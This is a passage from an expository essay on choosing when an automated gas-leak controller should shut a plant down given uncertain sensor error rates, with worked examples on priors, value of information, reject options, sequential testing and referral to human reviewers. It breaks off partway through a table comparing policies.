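A natural but incorrect alternative is to draw many pairs of H and F from their distributions, calculate the hazard probability for each pair, and average the results. At the plant, this simulation gives a hazard probability of 4.3% and an expected loss of 1.04, which leads to a shutdown. Winkler and Smith found this procedure in the medical literature, and several readers of their earlier work had told them to use it.

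Suppose, in a simpler case, that the sensor is equally likely to have a false-alarm rate of 1% or 3%, and that it detects 95% of leaks either way. In 100,000 shifts it would give 95 correct warnings at either rate, along with 999 false alarms at 1% or 2,997 at 3%. An alarm would therefore be real 8.7% of the time at the lower rate and 3.1% of the time at the higher one. The simple average of these two percentages is 5.9%.

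The simulation goes wrong because it still weights the two sensors equally after the alarm has sounded. The noisy sensor sounds more often, and would give 74% of the two sensors' 4,186 alarms. Weighting the sensors 74% and 26% gives an average of 4.5%, the same as the ratio of averages.

At the plant, the alarm raises the average false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 2.9%. If the engineer repeats the simulation with the updated distributions, the average returns to 3.5%.

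| Method | Probability of a leak | Expected loss if the plant runs | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 4.5% | 1.09 | Shut down |
| Ratio averaged over the old distributions (wrong) | 4.3% | 1.04 | Shut down |
| Ratio of averages, uniform prior | 3.5% | 0.85 | Run |
| Ratio of averages, Jeffreys prior | 4.0% | 0.96 | Run |

The Jeffreys prior is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution.

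The mistake is larger when the engineer knows less about F. In one of Winkler and Smith's examples, where 41 people with the disease and 41 without had in effect taken the test, the mistake is small. In another, the false-positive rate comes from only about 20 healthy people, and the wrong method gives a probability of disease of 0.20 instead of 0.13. For Smith's newborn daughter in the screening programme, it gives 0.14 instead of 0.05.

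An engineer may still want a range for p, if only to see how far better data could move it. To get one by Winkler and Smith's method, the engineer treats the alarm as real with probability p and false otherwise, adds it to the hit or false-alarm record accordingly, draws a pair of rates from the updated distributions, and repeats these steps many times. For the plant, the resulting range is roughly 1.5% to 8%, and the action threshold of 4.2% is well inside it.

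### Rates that move together

H and F are probably correlated, since both rise with the sensor's sensitivity. The correlation makes no difference for a single alarm, because one average in the formula contains only H and the other only F.

Correlation with the base rate does matter. Suppose half of all shifts have a leak probability of 0.0018 and half have 0.0002, and the controller can't tell which kind it is in. If the sensor detects 82% of leaks in the dangerous shifts and all of them in the safe ones, its hit rate averages 91% across shifts, but most leaks happen in the shifts where it detects only 82%. This correlation lowers the expected loss after an alarm from 0.85 to 0.79.

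Correlation between the base rate s and the false-alarm rate F changes the expected value of (1−s)F, the probability of a false alarm. When leaks are as rare as one in a thousand, 1−s is always close to 1 and the effect is negligible, but it is larger for common hazards. Suppose the base rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and the false-alarm rate is 1% when the base rate is 10% and 5% when it is 50%. The probability of a false alarm is then 1.7%, while an engineer who assumed independence would calculate 2.1%.

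The width of the error bars starts to matter when the same unknown rate enters the calculation twice. Suppose a second sensor of the same model also sounds. Both sensors have the same unknown H and F, and their errors are otherwise independent. The plug-in estimate puts the probability of a leak at 69%, and substituting the average rates lowers it to 57%. The correct calculation uses the averages of H² and F² and gives 53%. This is lower because the second alarm is partly evidence that this model of sensor sounds too often. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average, and the gap is proportionally much bigger for F, which is more uncertain relative to its size.

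### The case for ignoring the width

The plant's two options differ in expected cost by only 0.15, and the range for p covers both sides of the threshold. Someone testing a scientific hypothesis would call that inconclusive. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, rejected this standard for choices between medical treatments. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, restated the argument and estimated what the standard costs. It has four premises:

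1. Someone has to choose one of the options now. Keeping the present treatment is also a choice, so declaring the evidence inconclusive doesn't postpone anything.
2. The measure of benefit covers everything the decision-maker cares about.
3. A loss from wrongly adopting the new option is as bad as an equal loss from wrongly keeping the old one. It is a historical accident which of them counts as current practice.
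4. The choice involves no substantial sunk costs or irreversible effects.

The decision-maker should therefore take the option with the best expected result, however small its lead and however wide the interval around it. The width matters only for the separate decision of whether to gather more evidence. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a commentary on Claxton's paper, also supports basing the choice only on the mean, but recommends that analysts still report the uncertainty around it.

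Under a significance test, the plant's controller would keep its current policy, whether that is to shut down at every alarm or to ignore alarms, because the evidence for changing either policy is too weak to pass the test.

Collecting enough data to settle the matter would take a long time. Suppose the true rates were exactly the plug-in estimates, so that shutdowns were worthwhile. The two options would then cost the same at a false-alarm rate of 2.19%, very close to the true 2%. Even an operator who knew the hit rate exactly would need about 21,500 quiet shifts, or almost 20 years' worth, before an ordinary 95% interval for F could be expected to exclude 2.19%.

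Claxton and colleagues calculated the cost of such a delay for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Valuing a year of healthy life at $50,000, they estimated that the drug was worth $1,220 more per patient than no treatment over about four years. The estimate had a standard deviation of $2,168, with a 68% probability that the drug was worth its cost. The result was not significant by the usual rules, so doctors would have kept to the old practice, which had only a 32% chance of being better in the model. Keeping to it would have sacrificed benefits worth $1,064 million across all current and future American patients.

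That sum is only as reliable as the average it uses. The clinical trial lasted 24 weeks, and over that period the drug did not justify its cost. It did so only when the model counted costs and benefits beyond 54 weeks, and the estimate of how long the drug keeps working came from a survey of 13 clinical experts. Claxton and colleagues reply that assuming the drug stops working after 24 weeks is also a guess, and a less believable one. This seems right, but the dispute is then about where the average comes from rather than how wide the interval is.

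The premise that the decision can't be delayed fits an automated controller better than a health service. A health service can sometimes wait for a clinical trial, but a controller has to respond to a possible gas leak right away. The other premises are less secure.

### When a large loss is worse than its average

Claxton and colleagues accept that a decision-maker may care especially about rare catastrophes, and say that the measure of benefit should then include that concern. For a single alarm, this adjustment is enough. Suppose the operator regards a leak as 40 times as bad as a shutdown, although it costs only 24 times as much on average. The threshold falls to 2.5%, so the controller shuts down when p is 3.5%. The width of the error bars still has no effect, because running the plant has only two possible outcomes, a leak or no leak, and p already gives the probability of each.

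Wanting to avoid a large total loss over many shifts can change the best alarm setting. Stephenson works through a month of 30 daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30. Protection costs 0.1 and an unprotected event costs 1. The forecaster can catch more events by accepting more false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.08 gives the lowest expected cost. A user who instead wants to minimise the 99th percentile of the monthly total, the level that only one month in a hundred exceeds, should accept a rate of 0.23.

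With this protection, the user gives up nearly all the average benefit of the forecasts for a fairly modest reduction in cost in the worst months. On Stephenson's curve, the move raises the hit rate from about 47% to 75%, but it also raises the average monthly cost from 0.81 to 0.99, compared with 1 for never acting. Under his normal approximation, the 99th percentile of monthly cost falls from about 2.5 to 2.25.

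Stephenson's error rates are exact, so his result is about bad luck rather than uncertainty in the rates. Ades, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment recommendations based on Network Meta-Analysis*, propose a rule that penalises uncertainty in the estimates. They take the expected benefit of a new treatment over a standard one and subtract the expected loss from choosing the new one if it is really worse. For a treatment with an average benefit of 1, the adjusted value falls to half when the standard deviation reaches 2.3, and below zero at 3.6, where a cautious decision-maker keeps the standard treatment.

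Ades and colleagues offer the rule partly because official practice is inconsistent. NICE, the British body that assesses treatments, generally intends to pay less for a treatment whose benefits are uncertain. But it may pay more for one aimed at a rare disease, if better evidence is unlikely to appear.

Applying the rule to a controller could reduce protection. Suppose running is the standard option and shutting down is the new one. If the average rates had equalled the plug-in estimates, shutting down would have had an expected benefit of 0.09, with a standard deviation about five times as large, so the adjustment would have cancelled the shutdown. Caution about uncertain estimates is different from caution about leaks, so an operator who wants fewer leaks should raise L instead.

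### One unknown rate behind thousands of alarms

The sensor's false-alarm rate is the same unknown number at every alarm, so an error in estimating it doesn't average out. If a controller shuts down at every alarm, its total cost over 1,000 shifts has a standard deviation of about 9 units from chance and about 11 from the uncertain rates. Over 100,000 shifts, these grow to about 90 and about 1,100.

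If the true false-alarm rate is near the bottom of its range, shutting down at every alarm will cost about 1,100 units over those 100,000 shifts. If it is near the top, the cost will be about 5,300. Never acting would cost about 2,400 whatever the error rates are, since it ignores the sensor. A company that installs one model of sensor at a hundred plants faces the same uncertainty, because an error in its estimate of F would affect every plant.

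An operator who cares only about average cost should make the same choice for one alarm as for thousands, because multiplying both expected costs by the same number doesn't change which is lower. The width of the error bars matters to an operator who can't absorb a very large total cost, but it doesn't necessarily favour shutdowns. At the plant, an operator who mainly fears years of needless shutdowns has a further reason to ignore the alarm, while one who fears a single disastrous leak has a reason to obey it. An instruction to "be cautious" could therefore support either choice.

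Repetition also lets the operator learn. If engineers inspect the pipes after each alarm, a wrong estimate of F need not last for 100,000 shifts. The harm from a wrong estimate then depends on how fast the records improve and how soon someone revises the rule.

### When the controller can wait

Sometimes the controller has a third option, such as taking another reading before it decides. It should still choose the option with the lowest expected loss, but it can choose wrongly if it compares only the other two. The expected loss from waiting includes any damage done in the meantime, minus the expected reduction in loss from what the controller learns. The width of the error bars affects that reduction, so it can change what the controller does now.

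Irreversibility has a similar effect. Griffin (2010), in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, argues that the analysis should include the costs of reversing a decision, and that decisions about adopting a treatment and researching it further depend on each other. At the plant, an operator can restart after a needless shutdown but can't undo an explosion. L is too low if it includes the immediate damage from a leak but not the options lost for good.

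The present action can also determine what the operator learns later, since a shutdown may hide whether the alarm was real. Claxton separates the choice of action from the choice to gather evidence. The two choices are easiest to separate when the evidence comes from another source, such as a trial.

### When nobody trusts the prior

The most serious difficulty for the plant is that its answer depends on the prior. The expected loss is 0.85 with uniform priors, 0.96 with Jeffreys priors, and 1.09 with the plug-in estimates. If an engineer who knows similar sensors starts instead from an imaginary record of one false alarm in 100 quiet shifts, the average F becomes 1.7%. The expected loss then rises to 1.24, even with a uniform prior for H, and the controller should shut down after all.

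The arithmetic behind the switch from shutting down to running is therefore correct, but the switch is weak evidence about the plant because the uniform prior is unrealistic. It does show that the original decision to shut down was fragile. An argument that the interval's width is irrelevant doesn't help here, because it takes the average as given.

The screening case shows how large this effect can be. The plug-in false-alarm rate was zero, which implied that the baby certainly had the disorder. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) tried three priors, which gave average false-alarm rates from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 30,000 and put the chance of a real disorder between about 0.9% and 10.7%. Follow-up tests showed that the baby was healthy.

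If experts disagree about the prior, Smith and colleagues suggest that the analyst report the answer for each prior, since all of them may lead to the same action. At the plant, the priors do not all lead to the same action.

A longer record makes the choice of prior less important. If the plant had ten times as many trials with the same proportions of hits and false alarms, the expected loss would be 1.06 with uniform priors, 1.07 with Jeffreys priors and 1.09 with the plug-in estimate, and all three would favour a shutdown. Until the record is that long, an operator who can't defend any prior has to examine the whole range of answers or use a rule that needs no prior.

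### Uncertain costs

Uncertainty about C and L follows the same logic. If the size of the loss is independent of whether the sensor detects the leak, the expected loss from running is p times the average L. The threshold is therefore the average cost of acting divided by the average loss. Averaging the ratio C/L gives the wrong threshold. For example, if acting costs 1 and a leak is equally likely to cause a loss of 8 or 40, the ratio is either 12.5% or 2.5%, which averages 7.5%. The average loss is 24, so the correct threshold is still 4.2%.

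A sensor may detect large leaks more reliably than small ones, so after an alarm, L should be the average loss from the leaks that set it off. In the earlier example, nine leaks in ten cost 2 and the tenth costs 222. If the sensor detects every large leak but only 90% of the small ones, the average loss among detected leaks is 26.2 instead of 24. With the uniform-prior average for F, the expected loss from running is then 0.93, which is closer to the cost of a shutdown but still below it.

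*Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach, 2019) studies what happens when a system treats a rough estimate of the costs as exact. In its example, an email filter gives a message an 80% probability of being spam and assumes that blocking a good message costs $0.28 and letting spam through costs $0.04. Letting the message through has an expected cost of 0.8 × $0.04 = $0.032, and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.2 × $0.28 = $0.056, so the filter lets it through.

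The user's true costs are $0.21 for a blocked legitimate message and $0.07 for spam that gets through. On average, letting this message through costs 0.8 × $0.07, or $0.056, while blocking it costs 0.2 × $0.21, or $0.042. The filter should have blocked it, and its mistake cost the user an average of 1.4 cents. In the paper's text, the best decision under the true costs is to classify the message as "ham" (legitimate). That must be a slip, since it contradicts both the paper's figures and the next sentence, where the original decision is described as suboptimal.

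The error in the assumed losses changed the threshold but not the probability of spam. Under the assumed losses, the filter should block a message that is more than 87.5% likely to be spam, but under the true losses the threshold is 75%. The filter therefore lets through a message at 80% that it should block, while a message at 95% is blocked either way. As with the error rates, a wrong loss changes only decisions close to the threshold.

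Ferri and colleagues also calculate how much errors in the system's cost estimate can add to the loss over many decisions. They vary the estimate's scatter around the true value from none to so much that the estimate carries no information. If the system otherwise sets its thresholds optimally, and every split of the total between the two costs is equally likely, an uninformative estimate exactly doubles the expected loss.

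Much of that increase comes from trusting the estimate. If the hazard probability is 20% and the costs of the two errors always add up to 2, a controller that knows the true costs loses 0.16 on average, and one that trusts a worthless estimate loses 0.32. A controller that ignores the estimate and assumes the average cost of 1 for each error loses 0.20. An engineer with a noisy cost estimate for one plant should therefore move it towards the average for similar plants, just as a prior moves a false-alarm rate based on four events.

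Uncertainty about costs can also change which method of choosing a threshold works best. Ferri and colleagues compared two filters on real email. The first set its threshold directly from the estimated costs, and the second used the threshold that had given the lowest cost on its training data. The cost measure was one error's share of the two costs combined. With an estimated share of 0.15, the expected loss was about 0.1 for the first filter and about 0.2 for the second. If the true share was 0.4, the first filter's loss rose to just over 0.3, while the second's fell slightly. The test used a single decision tree on 1% of one dataset, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen. Engineers comparing threshold rules should test them with costs that are wrong by a realistic amount, as well as with the specified costs.

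## What to do when the margin is thin

With uniform priors, letting the plant run after an alarm has an expected loss of 0.85, and shutting it down has a loss of 1. The gap may be this small because the operator knows the error rates well and the two options have similar losses, in which case either will do. Or the operator may know the rates so poorly that the average losses are close while the true losses are far apart. A controller that has to choose immediately should take the option with the lower average loss in both cases, as Claxton and colleagues argue. The difference between the cases matters a great deal if the controller has time to check another instrument or can take a smaller precaution.

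### Toss-ups and flat maxima

In 1981 Kassirer and Pauker, the physicians who devised the treatment threshold, wrote about the "toss-up", a choice between treatments with nearly equal results. Krahn, Naglie and colleagues (1997), in *Primer on Medical Decision Analysis*, distinguish it from "we don't know", where one option may look clearly better but the inputs are too uncertain to tell which is. They test for this by varying each input over its plausible range, alone and then together with others, to see whether the preferred option changes. Richardson and Detsky, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, add that if the options remain tied throughout this test, the doctor can be confident that they are equivalent.

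Running the plant after an alarm and shutting it down have nearly equal expected losses, but this near-tie depends on the false-alarm rate F, which is uncertain. If F is at the bottom of its 95% range, running has an expected loss of about 2.4. If F is at the top, the loss is about 0.43. Running could therefore be much worse than shutting down, or much better.

By comparison, a second plant has a well-measured hit rate of 91% and an F of 2.1%, estimated from 100,000 quiet shifts. Continuing to run it after an alarm has an expected loss of 0.997. Even at the ends of the 95% range for F, the wrong choice would have an expected loss only about 0.04 higher than the right one. The choice therefore makes little difference, and further study of the sensor would waste money.

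Krahn and colleagues think that in a toss-up it is probably legitimate to decide based on factors outside the model, such as expense, the spread of good and bad outcomes, or the interests of other people. A plant operator could reasonably prefer whichever option the neighbours find less alarming. But the operator should not count a factor that C or L already includes.

A related result makes small errors in the threshold less worrying. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) studied why payments often fail to make experimental subjects choose the best threshold. They found that moving a threshold well away from its best position usually loses very little value, a property known as a flat maximum. In one example, both errors are equally bad and every probability is equally common. The best threshold is 1/2, but any threshold between 1/4 and 3/4 loses at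 most about 8% of the value.

A slightly wrong cutoff changes only decisions near the correct threshold, where the two options cost nearly the same. The range of cutoffs that barely raise the expected cost is narrower when one error is much more expensive than the other. If every hazard probability were equally common at the plant, a cutoff of 8.3%, twice the correct one, would raise the expected cost by about 2%, and a cutoff of 25% would raise it by 53%. Winterfeldt and Edwards also concede that a small percentage of a very large stake can still be a lot of money.

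An operator can therefore tolerate a modest error in C/L. Uncertainty about F is more serious, because an error in F shifts the estimated probability for every alarm in the same direction, possibly by a large amount.

### What it is worth to know the sensor better

The value of information puts a price on this uncertainty. It is the expected saving from learning something before deciding. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) gives the formula for perfect information in terms of benefits. In terms of costs, it is

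value = (lowest average cost now) − (average of the lowest cost once the rates are known)

Letting the plant run now has the lowest average cost, at 0.85 times the cost of a shutdown. With the average hit rate of 91%, shutting down would be cheaper if the false-alarm rate F were below 2.09%. After an alarm, there is about a 26% chance that F is that low, and in those cases a shutdown would save 0.37 shutdown costs on average. Learning the true F is therefore worth 0.26 × 0.37, or about 0.1 shutdown costs per alarm.

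Learning the true hit rate alone has no value because it would not change the controller's decision. The sensor missed one leak in 20 tests, but even if it detected every leak, the expected loss from running would rise only to 0.93, and the controller would still let the plant run. The miss rate matters for leaks that never set off the alarm, but it does not affect what to do once the alarm has sounded.

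Knowing F is worth only about 0.1 shutdown costs per alarm, but the same knowledge applies to every later alarm. The plant can expect about 26 alarms per thousand shifts, so knowing F would save about 2.4 shutdown costs per thousand shifts. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) makes the same point with a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. Uncertainty about the model's performance can lose at most three net detected cancers per thousand decisions, which becomes substantial when doctors make thousands of decisions a year.

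Nobody can learn F exactly, so the value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what a study is worth. Claxton and colleagues say that a study that costs more than this limit is not worthwhile. For a cheaper study, the analyst should calculate the value of the data it would produce at each sample size, subtract the cost of collecting them, and choose the size with the largest difference.

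Suppose the plant's engineers watch another 200 quiet shifts, which takes about ten weeks, and inspect the pipes after each alarm. The controller should start shutting down at alarms if they count three or fewer false alarms, and otherwise continue to let the plant run. The chance of three or fewer is about 36%, and the data are worth 0.05 of a shutdown's cost per later alarm, slightly more than half the value of knowing F exactly. If the sensor does not drift, the data would save the cost of about 28 shutdowns over the next 20 years, in return for about five pipe inspections.

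Ten weeks of data can therefore improve the choice, although a significance test might need almost 20 years of data. The gain from each extra observation shrinks as the dataset grows. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) likewise found that the value of perfect information about a prediction model fell as the sample used to build it grew.

These figures and the decision both depend on the uniform priors. The value of information is highest when the two options have equal average costs and falls as those costs move apart, so an engineer whose prior puts the costs closer together has more reason to collect data.

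### A second sensor, and a fault that both share

Evidence about this particular alarm is worth much more than evidence about the sensor. If the controller could find out for certain whether gas was escaping, it would order a shutdown only in the 3.5% of cases with a leak. The average cost would fall from 0.85 to 0.04, so certainty is worth 0.82 per alarm.

A second sensor provides most of that value if it has the same average rates and independent errors. If it also sounds, the probability of a leak rises to 57%, and the controller should shut the plant down. If it stays silent, the probability falls to 0.3%, and the plant should run. The average cost is 0.13, with 0.06 from shutdowns and 0.08 from leaks that the second sensor misses (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The second sensor is therefore worth about 0.7 per alarm, before subtracting the cost of buying and reading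 it.

This value falls sharply if something other than a leak sets off both sensors. Suppose fog causes some share of the first sensor's false alarms and always sets off the second sensor too. The first sensor's other false alarms are independent of the second sensor's, and the second sensor still detects 91% of leaks.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability of a leak if both sound | Value of the second sensor per alarm |
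|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.62 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 6.1% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 4.2% | 0.01 |

The value reaches zero at about 76%, because even two alarms then leave the probability of a leak below the action threshold. An operator who assumed independence would have expected to save 0.72 per alarm.

Buying a second sensor of the same model does little harm in itself. If both sensors share the same unknown H and F but make their errors independently, the second is still worth about 0.72. The harm comes from causes that trigger both at once, so a different kind of instrument may be a better purchase even if its error rates are worse. For example, a microphone can pick up the sound of escaping gas and does not react to fog.

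### Act, ignore or check

A controller that can check before acting needs two thresholds instead of one. The idea is usually called the reject option, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. In the simplest version, every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a smaller penalty, λ. Chow's rule is to decline whenever the more likely answer has a probability below 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1, the system should answer only when that probability is at least 90%.

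The plant's errors have different costs. A needless shutdown wastes 1. A missed leak wastes 23, since dealing with the leak would have cost 1 anyway. If a check costs R and always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when R is less than the expected waste of both shutting down and running:

R/23 < p < 1 − R

For R = 0.1, the controller should ignore alarms with a hazard probability below 0.43%, shut down above 90%, and check everything in between. At the original threshold of 4.2%, it should now check. *Removable Defects* (2026) stresses that such thresholds depend on the stakes, so an operator must be able to change them when the stakes change.

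Because real checks can be wrong, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* includes a test's reliability and risks in both thresholds. If the plant's check is the independent second sensor and reading it costs 0.1, the lower threshold rises slightly to 0.6%, but the upper one drops from 90% to 29%. Above 29%, a leak is so likely that the controller should act without reading the second sensor, which might miss it.

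Waiting has a further cost, because the hazard may strike before the check is finished. Suppose a real leak has some chance of doing its full damage of 24 during the check, in which case the plant does not also pay for a shutdown:

| Chance that a leak strikes during the check | Ignore the alarm below | Shut down at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 6.5% |

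Delay mostly lowers the upper threshold, since it does harm only if there is a leak. The plant's 3.5% stays inside the range in every row, so checking still has the lowest expected loss even if half of all leaks would strike before the check finishes. Without the check, the controller would have let the plant run, and those leaks would have struck anyway. Once the chance of a leak striking before the check finishes reaches about 86%, checking is not worthwhile at any leak probability.

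Chow's rule uses only the estimated probability, so it does not show whether that estimate is reliable. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity, where the evidence fits both answers, from novelty, where the system has seen few or no similar cases. A controller may assign a probability far from both thresholds to a reading unlike anything in its tests, so it needs a separate check for novelty and should refer such readings whatever their probability.

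### Taking readings until the evidence is strong enough

A controller can also take readings one at a time, using the sequential probability ratio test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each reading, the controller updates the likelihood ratio for all the readings so far. It shuts the plant down if the ratio reaches an upper limit, lets the plant run if the ratio reaches a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

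Wald's limits follow approximately from the error rates that the operator will accept for the whole procedure. If a is the permitted chance of a shutdown without a leak, and b is the permitted chance of missing a leak, then

upper limit = (1 − b)/a, lower limit = b/(1 − a)

Setting a at 0.1% and b at 1% gives limits of 990 and about 0.01. With the plant's average rates, each independent alarm multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 37, and each silence divides it by about 11. Two alarms in a row give a ratio of about 1,350 and end the test with a shutdown. After one alarm, the ratio falls below the lower limit only after four silences.

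These limits don't account for the base rate. Two alarms cross the upper limit, but leaks are so rare that the probability of one is still only 57%. To minimize expected loss, a controller should instead compare the loss from taking another reading with the loss that reading is likely to prevent.

That comparison depends heavily on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose the controller can read further independent sensors, each reading adds a loss of 0.1, and waiting is safe. Even after two alarms, the controller should read a third sensor, and a fourth if the third is silent, because this lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.85. But if a leak has a 10% chance of striking during each reading, waiting for the third sensor would add an expected loss of 1.4. This exceeds the loss from a shutdown, so the controller should shut down after the second alarm.

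The limits do not need to be exact. Winterfeldt and Edwards cite work by Rapoport and Burkheimer showing that expected value also changes little across different stopping rules. They cite DeGroot for the related point that when readings take few resources, the amount they take affects the best stopping rule much more than the stakes of the final decision do.

*Removable Defects* argues from the same mathematics that detection takes few readings. Because evidence multiplies, the number of readings needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability required. If a hazard becomes ten times as harmful and the permitted miss rate falls to a tenth, the number of readings rises by a fixed amount instead of tenfold. This holds only if the readings are independent, which a hundred readings taken in the same fog are not.

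### Limiting both error rates

Some operators would rather set a limit on each error rate than decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. But when hazardous and safe conditions produce similar readings, there may be no single cutoff that meets both limits. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, let the system leave some cases undecided, and try to leave as few as possible while keeping both error rates below their limits.

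Rava and Gang's method takes a score from any existing classifier and applies two cutoffs to it, leaving cases between them undecided. It tests every pair of cutoffs on labelled cases not used to build the classifier. For each pair, it counts the definite decisions and errors separately for the two kinds of case, and it selects the pairs with strong enough evidence that both error rates are below their limits. It then combines the decisions of those pairs into one rule. They prove that both true error rates will be below their limits with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier leaves more cases undecided.

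The rule can leave many cases undecided. Rava and Gang applied the method to records of 6,172 people in Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years. With both error rates limited to 30%, the rule made no prediction for 35.5% of people on average. That share rose to 64.0% with a 25% limit and 95.8% with a 20% limit.

The rule leaves cases undecided partly because data are limited. In a simulation with 10% limits and 500 calibration cases of each kind, it left 42.2% of cases undecided, while a rule based on the true distributions would have left 19.4%. The extra caution helps keep the true error rates within their limits. An earlier method set its cutoffs so that the observed error rates met the limits, and in Rava and Gang's simulations at least one true error rate exceeded its limit between 35.5% and 77.3% of the time. With their own method, this happened in at most 0.54% of trials.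 An engineer who sets a trigger so that the plant's test results only just meet a target makes the same mistake as the earlier method.

The guarantee does not depend on the base rate, so the operator may calibrate with many more leaks than normal operation would produce. But it holds only if the test leaks resemble real ones, and simulated leaks are often much easier to detect. The operator also needs enough test leaks. At the paper's default settings, even a system that decided all 20 of the plant's test leaks correctly could not support a miss-rate limit below about 17%.

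The two limits apply only to cases that receive a definite decision. A hazard in an undecided case doesn't count as an error, even if it causes an accident. The operator still has to choose what happens while a case is undecided and accept the consequences. The plant's present controller also receives only an alarm with no score, so it could not separate clear alarms from doubtful ones.

### Smaller and reversible precautions

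The controller may be able to do something less drastic than a shutdown. Suppose lowering the pressure in the pipes costs 0.2 and prevents 60% of the damage from a leak. After an alarm, the expected cost of lowering the pressure is 0.2 plus 40% of the expected leak damage of 0.85, or 0.54. That is lower than the expected cost of either running normally or shutting down.

In general, if a precaution costs k and averts a fraction e of the loss L, it beats both alternatives when

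k/(eL) < p < (C − k)/((1 − e)L)

Lowering the pressure has the lowest expected cost when the hazard probability is between 1.4% and 8.3%. A precaution can beat both of the other options only if its share of the protection is larger than its share of the cost. Lowering the pressure provides 60% of the protection for 20% of the cost.

A precaution can also give the controller time to check. If half of all leaks would strike during a check, reading the second sensor brings the plant's expected cost to 0.60. Lowering the pressure during the check reduces this to 0.55, including the 0.2 cost of lowering it.

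A reversible shutdown can let the controller check the second sensor without exposing the plant to damage during the delay. Suppose the controller can begin a shutdown immediately and cancel it at a loss of 0.1 if the second sensor does not raise an alarm. If starting the shutdown is enough to stop the damage during the check, the expected loss is 0.33, including 0.1 for reading the second sensor. Starting to shut down is then the right response to an alarm that would not justify a full shutdown.

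The controller should act before investigating when the hazard does permanent damage and the operator can undo the precaution. But some protective actions are also hard to undo. For example, an emergency stop might let the contents of a reactor set solid. In that case, letting the reactor run during a short check preserves the choice between running and shutting down, though a leak could do damage in the meantime.

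Estimates are also likely to be worst for irreversible choices. *High Stakes Decision Making* observes that people get few chances to practise decisions with large consequences that are hard to reverse, and that theory offers them little guidance. An operator who has never seen a major leak has the same problem estimating L. This is another reason to look for a precaution that works over a wide range of values, since its advantage does not depend on an exact threshold.

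### Referring the alarm to a person

Operators often send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who can also be wrong. The cost model therefore treats the reviewer as another detector, with a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a delay.

Suppose a reviewer looks at camera pictures after each alarm and orders a shutdown for 80% of real leaks and 10% of false alarms. Each review costs 0.05 in staff time, and 10% of leaks cause damage before the review ends. The expected cost is 0.41 per alarm, less than half that of ignoring the alarm. This reviewer is less accurate than the second sensor but still well worth consulting.

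When the margin is thin, even a weak second opinion is useful if it brings new evidence. With no delay or staff cost, a reviewer would improve on always running the plant if they ordered shutdowns about 1.2 times as often for real leaks as for false alarms. A reviewer who knows only that the alarm has sounded can't do this, because their decisions would be unrelated to whether a leak exists. The referral would then add cost without improving the choice. The same happens if fog has both set off the sensor and blocked the camera's view.

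The reviewer's performance also depends on how many cases arrive. One plant sends an alarm about every 39 shifts, but a control room covering a hundred such plants would receive about 2.6 per shift, 96% of them false. If the extra work caused the reviewer to miss half of the leaks, and half of all leaks struck before the review ended, the expected cost would rise to 0.79. Even with the same sensors, the referral would lose almost all its benefit.

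When staff are limited, an operator can raise R, the penalty for each referral in Chow's rule, until the number of referred cases fits the staff available. Raising R moves both thresholds inwards, so the controller refers the cases where review reduces expected loss the most and decides the rest itself. The operator should measure the reviewer's error rates under that workload, not in a quiet trial with one case at a time.

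The controller may need more than its confidence to choose which cases to refer. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that, when a system can use only a restricted set of decision rules, the best cases to refer are not simply those in which it is least confident. The plant's controller gives every alarm the same 3.5%, so it cannot use confidence to choose between them. A separate rule could send the reviewer the alarms from sensors with a clear camera view, where a person can add the most. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) connects the two approaches by showing that one such rule is equivalent to Chow's rule applied to a distribution of cases adjusted for the expert.

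Finally, the operator has to decide how the plant runs while the controller waits for an answer, and what happens if none comes. If the plant keeps running as normal, an unanswered referral has the same result as ignoring the alarm. The controller could instead lower the pressure at once and begin a shutdown if no one answers within a fixed time. That time limit should depend on how quickly a leak does damage, even if reviewers usually need longer.

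## Deciding when no probability for the error rates can be trusted

Every method so far needs a probability distribution for the false-alarm rate F, or at least a single best estimate. An operator who can't defend any prior may still be willing to state a range, such as 0.8% to 5%, without claiming that any value in it is more probable than another. That range came from a Beta distribution with a uniform prior, but a standard confidence interval, which needs no prior, gives almost the same range, 0.5% to 5%.

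Several rules can choose a policy using only a range of possible error rates, without probabilities. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the hit rate H is exactly 0.909, and let F be the false-alarm rate. Over a thousand shifts, a controller that shuts down at every alarm has an expected loss of 3.1 + 999F, while one that ignores alarms has an expected loss of 24. These are equal when F is 2.09%.

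### Dominance, worst cost and worst regret

| Policy, costs per thousand shifts | Cost if F is 0.8% | Cost if F is 5% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at every alarm | 11.1 | 53.0 | 29.0 |
| Ignore every alarm | 24 | 24 | 12.9 |
| Keep the plant shut | 1,000 | 1,000 | 989 |

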